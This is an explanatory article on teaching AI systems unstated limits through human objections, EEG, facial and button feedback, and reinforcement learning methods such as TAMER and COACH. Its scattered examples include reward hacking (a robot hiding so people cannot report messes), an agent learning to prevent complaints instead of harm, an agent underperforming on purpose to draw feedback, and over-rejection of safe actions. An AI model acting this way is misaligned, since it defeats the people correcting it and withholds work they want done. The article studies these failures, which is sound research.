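# Teaching AI systems common sense through negative human feedback and real-world trial and error

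## What is proposed, and the terms it needs

Some researchers propose that AI systems could learn acceptable conduct partly as children do, by acting and then changing their behaviour when somebody objects or something breaks. The proposal applies to robots, game-playing programs, and language models, which are the programs behind chatbots and learn from large amounts of text. Supporters hope that systems will learn limits this way that no designer wrote down. The idea dates back to at least 1950 and has drawn new attention since 2025.

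Suppose a family tells its household robot to tidy the living room. The robot puts all the paper on the floor in the recycling, including a supermarket flyer, a tax form somebody had spread out to fill in, and a drawing by the family's youngest child. The robot did what the family asked, but almost any adult visitor would have checked first. The robot lacks the visitor's common sense, which here means knowledge of the unstated limits on acceptable conduct that people expect others to respect.

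*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed a fictional office-cleaning robot that should treat stray candy wrappers differently from stray cellphones. A designer who worries about a vase can take points away for knocking it over. But the robot could ruin many other things in the room, including the walls and the electrical sockets, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They wrote that the designer really means something closer to doing the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

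Context makes the list longer still. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used American ratings of 37 ordinary behaviours in each of 15 situations, 555 combinations in all. On a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), reading scored 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk. A rule about reading would need at least those exceptions. The 555 combinations also leave out who else is present and what a particular family tolerates.

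### Learning from reward

The robot acts according to a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. When the robot finds a sheet of paper on the floor, its policy might give a 90% probability to putting it in the recycling bin and 10% to putting it on the table. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and a training procedure changes its policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. The reward is a number that the system is trained to increase.

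Suppose the robot earns 1 point for putting a sheet in the bin and 0.8 for putting it on the table, which takes longer, and somebody objects to one binned sheet in twenty. If each objection subtracts 10 points, binning a sheet averages 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, so training moves the policy toward the table. If each objection subtracts only 2 points, binning averages 0.9 points, and the robot keeps throwing sheets away, including tax forms. Whether objections teach the robot a limit therefore depends on their weight relative to the task reward and on how often people object.

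The robot must sometimes put a sheet on the table to discover that doing so brings more reward. Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them, and it is the main source of danger in trial and error. Amodei and colleagues wanted their robot to experiment with ways of mopping, but never to put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. If the tidying robot shreds the drawing, it makes an irreversible error, meaning one whose effects nobody can undo, and anything it learns comes too late to save that drawing. An owner who grabs the paper first makes an intervention, which means blocking or replacing an action before it takes effect.

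Negative feedback is any human reaction showing that a system's behaviour was unwelcome, from a pressed button to a frown. People give explicit feedback to rate or correct the system, for instance with a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is a reaction given for some other purpose, which developers treat as a rating. The owner who takes the tax form out of the bin is trying to get it back, not to train the robot. A chatbot user who rephrases a request, or a programmer who undoes an edit, also gives implicit feedback.

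Nobody will watch a robot all day, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the feedback that people would give. They use its predictions as the reward when no person is watching. These predictions can be wrong, which makes reward hacking possible, meaning that the robot raises its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that hides when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess.

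Developers can do all of this with a fixed set of past reactions, or they can update the system from its own current interactions, which is called online learning. The comparison with a child implies online learning.

People who want AI systems to learn from objections often call the method "negative reinforcement", which causes confusion because most of the proposals describe what psychologists call punishment. Reinforcement makes behaviour more common, and negative reinforcement does so by removing something unpleasant. For example, a driver learns to fasten the seat belt sooner because doing so stops the warning chime. Punishment is a consequence that makes behaviour rarer, such as the owner's shouting when it leads the robot to bin fewer forms. Negative reinforcement can occur at the same time. If the shouting lasts until the robot backs away from the bin, the silence reinforces backing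 away, along with anything else that stops the shouting.

### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave an early version of the proposal in his paper on whether machines can think. He wanted a program that could pass for a person in written conversation, and he estimated that sixty people writing code for fifty years might manage it. He suggested a quicker route, which was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

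Part of the teaching would use punishment and reward signals. A punishment signal makes the events shortly before it unlikely to happen again, and a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur. Turing added that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings. He had built one such child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

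He also acknowledged that such signals carry little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to memorise. If a child had to discover the text by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, the child would end up very sore. One yes-or-no signal separates two possibilities, and twenty separate about a million (2 to the power 20). A single line of forty letters would take about 190 signals if every letter were equally likely. Real sentences are more predictable, so a line would take fewer, but a poem has many lines.

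Turing concluded that punishments and rewards can at best be part of the teaching, and that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels. Once the machine has learned to obey orders in some symbolic language, the teacher can give it orders and needs far fewer punishments. For the tidying robot, the instruction "ask before you throw away anything with handwriting on it" can replace many scoldings.

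Two of his other remarks still apply. He recommended including a random element in the machine, because learning is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and many behaviours probably would. Searching this way is now called exploration. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what happens inside the pupil, but able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Such a teacher can see that the robot has stopped binning drawings, but may not know what it learned.

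### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Later writers changed the source of the reward. In 2001, for example, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for human happiness, as shown in faces and voices. In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton put forward a much broader scheme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Sutton is a Turing Award winner, and Silver, his former doctoral student, led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Their essay is mainly about capability. They argue that systems which learn from human data cannot go far beyond what humans already know, and that agents (systems that act over many steps) should learn mostly from their own experience, over months or years. The essay's passages on unwelcome behaviour follow from that argument.

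Their central distinction is between human prejudgement and grounded rewards. Today, they write, developers mostly rely on prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. They want grounded rewards, which measure those consequences. For example, an expert can prejudge a cake recipe, but a person who eats the cake can report whether it tasted good. A health assistant could take its reward from resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. People still have a role in this scheme, as part of the environment in which the agent acts. An annotator might read the robot's plan to "put loose paper in the recycling" and approve it. The grounded signal would come the next evening, when the owner looks for the tax form and finds that the robot has recycled it.

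A single measured quantity makes a poor goal, so Silver and Sutton let the user shape the reward. They suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward as a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. They describe this as optimisation on two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns the policy that collects the most reward under the network's adjustable settings, w. At the upper level, users' reported satisfaction is used to change w so that the resulting policy leaves them more satisfied. The advantage is that a little human feedback steers a large amount of learning from measurements. But Turing's limit applies to the upper level too, because an occasional "not satisfied" does not show which of many settings was wrong.

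In a discussion of safety near the end of the essay, Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent that learns from experience could recognise when its behaviour triggers human concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change that behaviour. This is almost the same as the child comparison, with a facial expression or tone of voice replacing the button. They extend the idea to the agent's goal, arguing that people can often correct a badly chosen reward function step by step, through trial and error. Their example is a well-known thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips until it has used up the world's resources. They argue that signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward function before that happens, much as people revise the targets they set for each other once they see someone gaming them.

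Silver and Sutton acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" between what a system pursues and what people want from it. They also concede that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in, and that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret. Their essay only sketches the two-level scheme and reports no experiment with it. The word "before" in the paperclip example is important because correction by trial and error depends on people noticing early errors while they can still repair them. Critics add that an agent may learn to prevent the complaint instead of the harm. Deciding what to do with a sheet of paper on the floor often has no clear right or wrong answer, and The Decoder questioned whether reinforcement learning generalises well outside board games and certain mathematical tasks, especially to problems of this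 kind.

Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). The company's stated aim is superintelligence through reinforcement learning, so investors are backing the general method. Their investment is not evidence that the method teaches common sense.

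### What language models already have, and what they lack

Unlike Turing's child, which began with blank sheets, a current language model has already been trained when it starts dealing with users. Developers first train it to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of that text shows people objecting to things, as in advice columns, complaints to landlords and novels, so a model that predicts it well has to pick up a good deal about what people find unacceptable. Developers then pay annotators to write good answers and to choose the better of two answers. They train a reward model on those choices and use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers that score well. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Silver and Sutton's terms it is prejudgement, because annotators seldom experience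 the results of the answers they rate.

These two stages teach models more than one might expect. Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate the average American rating for each of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation. Its estimates were closer to the average than the ratings of every one of the 555 people in the comparison, each of whom had rated 50 combinations. Three later models beat between 96% and 98.7% of the participants. The comparison favours the models, because they predicted an average while the people gave their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues credit learning from language alone, but commercial models of this kind have normally been trained on annotator ratings too, so the study cannot separate the two. The errors were also systematic. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 for reading in church, which Americans rated 6.43 on average, and different models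 tended to go wrong on the same items.

Predicting a norm is also easier than keeping to it in the middle of a task. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested both with simulated household chores. Given one action and a description of the room, Google's Gemini-3-pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. When asked for whole plans, in scenes with an average of 12 hazards, such as a metal spoon inside a microwave, it completed 78.19% of the tasks safely, and the other eight models stayed below 65%. Some of that drop may come from plans that failed for reasons unrelated to safety, since a plan had to finish the task to count.

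Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, separated those two causes. Their opening example is a robot that hears "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." Leaving the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer both carry out the instruction, but only the drawer keeps it from the child. They tested 23 models on 1,044 hard tasks of this type without telling the models which actions were dangerous. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan on 0.4% of the tasks and produced a dangerous plan on more than 28%.

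Zhang and colleagues also found that the share of tasks a model completes safely is close to the product of two rates: how often its plans work and how often they avoid danger. A model at 50% on both would complete about 25% of the tasks safely. Among 18 open-source models, each tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to the first rate but only 4.5 to the second, so size alone does little to help models avoid danger. Three proprietary models with extra reasoning avoided danger 71% to 81% of the time, so training can raise the rate, though their makers have not published enough to show how. Breaches of privacy and social norms, the cases most like the drawing on the floor, made up a larger share of the tasks in which danger was harder to avoid.

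Software agents have the same trouble. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests them on 205 phone-assistant scenarios in which the request leaves out something important. For example, "Delete old documents to free up space" does not mean deleting active projects or files that have no backup. An agent could discover each unstated requirement by looking around before acting. The best of 16 models met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios, and models often failed because they acted without looking. This result does not show how often agents fail in daily use, because the test included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and the agents could not ask the user questions. The models in all three tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

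Reactions and consequences could add local facts. No book records that a particular family fills in its tax forms on the living-room floor, and an average over American raters won't reveal it, but a single objection might. Reactions also bear on what a system did, and the three tests found the weakness in conduct. None of the tests involved training a model on objections, so they don't show that objections would correct it.

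Pretraining makes the old proposal more plausible in one respect. Turing worried that punishment carries almost no information, which is true for a learner that starts with no knowledge. But a model already trained on a lot of text about tax forms, children and drawings can narrow the owner's anger down to a few likely reasons, and a few signals may be enough to choose among them.

Carrying out the proposal involves five tasks: choosing which human reactions to learn from, collecting enough of them, using objections to change the model, limiting the damage that trials do, and checking what the system has learned.

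## Choosing which human reactions to learn from, and reading them correctly

When the tidying robot recycles a tax form, its owner might press a button, say "not that one", frown, or pull the form out of the bin. If the owner were wearing an electrode cap, it would also record a brain response to the mistake. These reactions differ in how much effort they take, how soon they arrive, how often a machine misreads them and how clearly they show which action was at fault. All of them are difficult to learn from because people don't give praise and blame in the way reinforcement learning is designed to handle.

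### Buttons, words and corrections

A robot can easily tell whether its owner pressed plus or minus, but it is harder to tell what the press refers to. People usually press 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they have in mind, according to MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. The robot in their trials chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would usually have made 6 to 24 more choices by the time a press arrived. If an owner presses minus as the robot drops a tax form into the bin, they may be objecting to the drop or to the robot picking up the form in the first place.

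Buttons also require somebody to watch the robot, judge what it does and press in time, and a household robot would need this feedback for years. Trainers in several button studies gave plenty of feedback at first but very little later. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports the same decline among museum visitors who trained a video-game character for 15 minutes.

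A spoken or written objection takes a few seconds longer, but it can specify both the action and the reason, so it can replace many button presses, as Turing expected orders to do. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal let people train a software agent with rewards, and Li and colleagues report that the agent did better when the trainers could also advise it on what to do next. A machine can misread words too. "Oh, wonderful" is praise after a robot finds a lost earring but a complaint after it shreds a drawing. Some systems avoid this problem by giving certain words a fixed meaning. Cobot, a program in an online text world, learned from "reward" and "punish" commands that users typed, though its developers also had trouble because users gave less and less feedback.

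A correction, such as pulling the form out of the bin, takes no extra effort from the owner. It may come hours after the mistake, but it shows which object the robot mishandled and where that object should have gone. Undoing a program's edit is similar. But a correction doesn't always mean the robot made a mistake. An owner may fish a flyer out of the bin because they suddenly want the phone number on it, even though recycling it was reasonable at the time. Corrections can also prevent harm if they come early enough, which is a separate use from teaching.

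### Faces

People scowl at robot vacuum cleaners whether or not anything learns from it, so giving this feedback takes no extra effort. But *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists several reasons why faces are hard to interpret. A smile can mean satisfaction or frustration. The reaction may follow the event after a varying delay, or come before it if the person anticipates it. Some expressions last less than half a second, and the person may be reacting to something else in the room.

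Li and colleagues measured how often a machine misreads faces. They invited visitors at a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, to train a character in a version of Super Mario by pressing one key for praise and another for blame, while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers kept data from 498 of the 561 participants. They told some visitors that facial expressions would also train the character, but only the keypresses did, because reading faces live was still too difficult. They showed some visitors a leaderboard with the scores of relatives or friends training characters in the same room.

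Afterwards the researchers trained a neural network to tell praise from blame in two-second clips centered on a keypress. They tested it on people whose faces it had not seen in training. The network was right 66% of the time for visitors who had heard nothing about faces and saw no leaderboard, 70% for those who knew about the faces, 73% for those who saw a leaderboard, and 78% for those with both. Guessing was right about 50% of the time.

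The network did worst with the most natural reactions, misreading 31% of the blame as praise and 38% of the praise as blame. People who think a machine is reading their face tend to exaggerate, which improves accuracy but makes their expressions deliberate signals, like button presses. The clips were also easier than real life because each one surrounded a keypress, so the network never had to detect whether the person was reacting to the character at all.

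To test whether such readings are good enough to learn from, Li and colleagues reran the recorded sessions with the network's guess in place of each keypress. At accuracies of 66% to 73%, the character did only a little better than with random feedback. At 78% it scored about 10, compared with about 20 when every guess was correct.

Cui and colleagues recorded reactions closer to the frown at the vacuum cleaner, because they never asked anyone to teach. They told 17 observers only that the experiment would record their reactions for research. The observers watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. They had a reason to care how the taxi did because their own pay rose with its earnings.

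Before training a network, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. Each watched the observers' faces beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, they averaged 0.21. Five of the six beat chance, but only one, who scored 0.57, did so by a statistically reliable margin. Since people who study this subject found the reactions hard to interpret, a robot can be expected to have difficulty too.

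The researchers then trained a network to estimate which of the three rewards the taxi had just received, using video of the observer from before and after the event. Ten new people watched a taxi that used these estimates live. After every reaction, the taxi updated the probability of each possible ranking of the objects and drove in the best way for the most probable one. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than it would have by driving randomly, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to good driving. However, three kinds of object allow only six rankings, and the observers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at.

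An adapted version of the network also worked with a robot arm that sorted cans for recycling. It ranked eight of the arm's movements by how positive the observers' faces looked, and its ranking agreed with the true one at 0.70 on the same scale. That figure comes from averaging over 14 observers, more people than a family usually has.

### Brain responses to errors

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp. When people notice an error, their own or somebody else's, the recording shows a characteristic dip and rise within about half a second, called the error-related potential. People produce this signal involuntarily, so providing it takes no effort beyond wearing the cap and sitting through the calibration.

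In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017) had people watch a robot reach for one of two objects while a light showed them which was correct. The robot first moved its arm sideways toward its choice. The system recorded 800 milliseconds of EEG from 48 electrodes, then took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to decide whether the person had noticed a mistake. If so, the robot switched to the other object.

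Of the twelve participants, seven only watched and five controlled the robot. The researchers analysed four of those five. Even with all of a person's recordings available for training, the system classified 64% of the trials correctly, compared with 56% by chance, and its live accuracy was lower. The system could identify which action to classify only because the researchers had fitted a switch under the arm to register the instant it moved.

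When the system misread the person, the robot's wrong response set off a second error signal about twice as large as the first. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues think it was stronger because the person expected the robot to obey. In recordings where the robot had chosen correctly and then wrongly switched, a classifier recognised these second signals with 87% accuracy. This suggests that a robot could act on its first reading and reverse if it detects a second, stronger signal, though the researchers did not test this live.

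*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used a person's brain signals as a robot's only reward. A robot arm had to learn which of the person's hand gestures meant left, right and forward. After each move it received 1 if the person's EEG showed no error response and 0 if it did. Seven people taught a simulated arm and seven taught a real one. With the simulated arm, the error detector averaged 91% accuracy, giving equal weight to errors and correct moves, and the arm moved correctly 89% of the time. With the real arm, the figures were 90% and 92%.

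The results behind those averages varied widely between people. For two of the seven people who taught the real arm, the detector caught only 50% and 57% of the robot's mistakes. Calibration with the real arm also took four sets of 12 minutes. The researchers gave the arm a head start by letting it practise each gesture three times with simulated perfect feedback, though in a test with one participant it still learned without this practice.

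A brain response can come before an action has gone wrong. *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* describes error responses during a continuous movement, when the user merely expected the robot to pass too close to an object. These responses could help people with severe motor disabilities, who may be unable to press a button. But they make the faulty action harder to identify, because they may come before a collision or without one.

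Conditions at home would probably weaken the signal. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, all from laboratories, and put the average detection accuracy between 54% and 87.2%. In one study, people's error responses shrank when they did difficult mental arithmetic at the same time, and in another they shrank as people got bored. The owner of a tidying robot is likely to be busy with something else while it works.

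The 54% comes from *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, by DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, which describes a system that paired brain signals with corrections. A supervisor used hand gestures, read from the arm muscles, to redirect a robot that was choosing targets for drilling. The system recognised 66% of leftward gestures and 85% of rightward ones, yet the robot ended up at the correct target 97.3% of the time, according to the review. This may be because a supervisor who sees the robot going the wrong way can gesture again. Only two or three people tested each detector.

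Recent work has tried to do without calibration for each user, which *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) names as an obstacle to wider use. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a detector for each of 12 people on EEG recordings of the other 11. They used its output to teach a simulated arm to move a can past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of its attempts, compared with 54% with a detailed reward that engineers had written by hand and 0% with only a reward for success and a penalty for collisions. They replayed EEG from people who had earlier watched a real robot, not the simulated arm, so the experiment is better evidence about learning from a noisy signal than about how a live person would react.

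### Why a reaction is not a reward

Giving each human reaction a number and having a robot maximise the total can fail even if the robot reads every reaction perfectly.

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to walk to its charging dock and gives it +1 for each step toward the dock and −0.5 for each step away. A robot that steps forward and then back gains 0.5 points and ends up where it started, and it can repeat this indefinitely. Twenty rounds earn 10 points, while walking two steps to the dock and stopping earns 2, so a robot that maximises its total will keep stepping back and forth and never reach the dock.

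Reinforcement learning usually multiplies later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay, but this doesn't reliably stop a robot from repeating steps to collect more reward. Suppose a robot is one step from its dock, and the trainer gives it 1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing is worth 1, while stepping back and forth forever is worth about 2.1. Finishing is worth more only if the factor is below about 0.82, and a robot with a factor that low would give little weight to rewards ten steps away. The trainer could instead penalise a backward step by at least as much as a forward step earns, but would then have to check all their ratings for loops of this kind, which ordinary users will not do.

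People's habits make such loops more likely. Thomaz and Breazeal, in *Teachable robots* (2008), found that trainers gave more praise than blame, and that they sometimes rewarded the robot to encourage an action it had not yet taken. The imbalance varies with the task. In the data Li and colleagues analysed, praise made up only 52% of key presses (107,395 for praise and 99,702 for blame).

Mark Ho and colleagues, in *Teaching with rewards and punishments* (2015), tested two accounts of what trainers mean by their ratings. In the first, the trainer expects the learner to collect as much reward as possible, and so should avoid ratings that let it gain reward by repeating a loop of actions. In the second, the trainer expects the learner to take each rating as a message about the action. People trained virtual animals in two experiments, rating isolated actions in one and a learner that changed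 over time in the other. Their ratings fitted the second account better in both experiments. These trainers used +1 to tell the learner that an action was right, and they had no reason to think about what a long series of +1s would add up to.

Developers still add human reactions to the reward, and the result depends heavily on the weight given to those reactions. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) computed, at each step, the probability p that a person would see the arm's action as a mistake. They added α × (0.5 − p) to a reward for success and a penalty for collisions, and tried several values of the weight α. As in the other simulated arm experiment, they used recorded EEG.

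| Weight α on the brain signal | Successful attempts | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no brain signal) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the lowest success rate. Kim and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious. The formula may also contribute. If p is 0.3, each step earns 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 whether or not it moves the can closer to the goal, so in a live system a robot could collect reward just by avoiding anything people object to. The collision figures are less reliable than the success rates, because they varied enormously between runs and fell below the baseline at only two of the five weights.

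### TAMER: predicting the rating

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER, the method that trained the Mario character, avoids the loop by never adding up ratings. Li and colleagues describe how it works.

1. The robot acts, and the trainer presses plus or minus when they feel like it.
2. The program spreads each press over recent actions, according to how likely each is to be the one the trainer meant. If it assumes a delay anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, and the robot acts every 33 milliseconds, about 18 actions each get one eighteenth of the press.
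3. A model predicts the rating for each action in each situation. The program compares the prediction with the rating that the action received and shifts the prediction part of the way toward it. If the model predicted 0.2, the rating was 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new prediction is 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28.
4. The robot takes the action with the highest predicted rating in its current situation.

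In the original version, the discount factor is 0, so the robot ignores future ratings. At every point on the way to the dock, the model predicts +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so the robot goes forward. The trainer does the long-term thinking by considering where a step leads before praising it.

This makes learning fast. One of the researchers trained Mario to about 120 points in 12 rounds of the game, while a standard reinforcement learning program, without help from a person who knew how to play, needed about 500 rounds for a similar score.

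TAMER assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same rating every time. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. Each dog behaved as described for two rounds, then in the third took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

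For the first step of that third round, workers gave an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The step was identical, so the workers were comparing it with what they had seen the dog do before. Similarly, a family might praise the tidying robot for putting a drawing on the table after it had spent a week recycling drawings, but complain about the same behaviour a month later, once they expect the robot to ask.

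### COACH: treating the rating as a comment

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this habit. They assume that a rating reflects an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the robot normally does in that situation.

Suppose that recycling a drawing is worth 2 to the family, leaving it on the table is worth 6 and asking is worth 10. While the robot nearly always recycles drawings, leaving one on the table has an advantage of 6 − 2 = +4, and the family praises it. Once the robot nearly always asks, leaving one on the table has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4, and the family objects. Asking now has an advantage of 10 − 10 = 0, so the family stops praising it. This is one reason, besides tiredness, that trainers may give less feedback as a robot improves.

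COACH adjusts the policy directly from the ratings, without modeling them. A positive rating makes the rated action more likely, a negative rating makes it less likely, and a stronger rating causes a bigger change. The program finds the direction to move the policy's settings that would make the action more probable, multiplies it by the rating, and takes a small step in the resulting direction. On the walk to the dock, each +1 makes stepping forward more likely and each −0.5 makes stepping back less likely. If trainers rate actions by their advantage, this procedure settles on a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might still be better.

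To deal with delay, the program applies a rating to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier and, more weakly, to what came before that. In the robot trials, the credit from an ordinary +1 or −1 rating halved with roughly every 0.45 seconds further back in time. For a special +4 rating, the halving time was almost four minutes, which let the trainer reward a whole sequence at once.

The trials used a small wheeled robot with a camera. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, such as backing away from a ball or travelling between a ball and a cylinder, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. Praise could also make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer taught the robot to stay near the ball by pressing plus many times in quick succession, and then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder.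 When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, and the trainer pressed plus once. The robot then drove forward, because TAMER had predicted a high rating for staying, received a low one, and lowered its estimate until driving forward had the higher predicted rating. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

These results come from one trainer, who was a co-author and knew which teaching habits COACH could use. The dog experiment also only partly supports the theory. A dog that had been alright and stayed alright had an advantage of about zero, so its rating should have been neutral, but its average was the harshest of the three. People do rate behaviour against what they expect, but not by the exact formula. An AI system that learns limits from objections may therefore get a complaint only because its behaviour fell short of what the person expected, and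 may get none because the person has come to expect less.

### Silence, and reluctance to punish

A trainer who says nothing may approve, may have given up, or may have left the room. COACH makes no change when it receives no feedback, and the version of TAMER in the museum experiment paused its learning until the next keypress. SABL, a program by Robert Loftin and colleagues, instead draws conclusions from silence, using an estimate of how often a particular trainer comments on good and bad actions.

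If an owner scolds the robot for 80% of its mistakes and praises only 20% of its correct actions, the owner stays silent after 20% of mistakes and 80% of correct actions. So if an action was equally likely to be right or wrong, silence makes it 80% likely that the action was right. For an owner with the opposite habits, silence makes it 80% likely that the action was wrong. Loftin's programs learned faster than programs that treated feedback as a number, according to Li and colleagues. But SABL assumes that ratings do not depend on how the learner has been behaving, and the dog experiment contradicts that. SABL would also go wrong if it counted silence as approval when the owner was out of the room.

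A robot can get more feedback from its trainer by behaving badly. Knox and colleagues programmed an agent to perform worse on purpose whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agents ended up performing worse. For a robot that handles tax forms, asking a question would be a safer way to get feedback.

People's feelings about punishment also affect the data. Thomaz and Breazeal suggested that trainers may praise so much because they want to motivate the learner, as if it could be discouraged. Yet the workers who trained the virtual dog were willing to be harsh. The negative side of their slider had labels for scolding and a mild electric shock, and they gave the alright dog a median of −23.5 for a step that broke no rule. They may have found it easier to punish a cartoon dog than a machine in the same room. The robot in the experiment by Salazar-Gomez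 and colleagues displayed an embarrassed face whenever the system detected an error, which could make an owner more lenient. If an owner feels sorry for the robot and says nothing when it recycles a drawing they wanted, the robot can't distinguish that silence from the silence of an owner who never wanted the drawing.

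## Collecting enough reactions from real users

A household robot learns from one family. A popular chatbot has millions of users, but most of them never react to an answer, and the ones who do differ from the rest. Serious errors are also rare, so the few complaints about them are hard to find among thousands of complaints about minor things.

### Cobot's small group of teachers

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an early attempt to learn from a whole community. The program, also called Cobot, was a character in LambdaMOO, an online text world, and spent most of its time in a room where five to twenty people were usually chatting. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other, quoting a newspaper, starting a word game or staying silent. It learned from typed "reward" and "punish" commands and from some ordinary gestures, counting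 a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak blame.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Of those users, 218 gave 20 or fewer. One user, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. Cobot learned User M's taste very well, and its policy for them chose a word game 99% of the time. For most other users it learned almost nothing, and its nine actions stayed about equally likely.

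The average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues offer two other explanations: users got bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and satisfied users stopped commenting. User M gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences, and so did another dedicated trainer. Trainers who rate behaviour against what they expect, as COACH assumes, would do the same.

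Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and blended the policies of whoever was in the room. This kept User M from deciding how Cobot treated everyone else, but it made the shortage of feedback worse. A user who gave 20 reactions had provided only about two for each action, and even those could be affected by the user's mood, who else was present, or a typing mistake.

### How much feedback one skill takes

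In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues measured how much feedback was needed to teach a single skill. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated one-legged robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. Using a reward model trained on these choices, the robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour. Later work on chatbots built on this paper.

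The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected all of them at the start, the reward model was trained only on clumsy early behaviour, which gave it no basis for scoring what came later. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on forever. A tidying robot could have a similar problem if its owners stop reacting while it still only picks up paper, because their feedback would give it little guidance on what it should do once it starts opening drawers.

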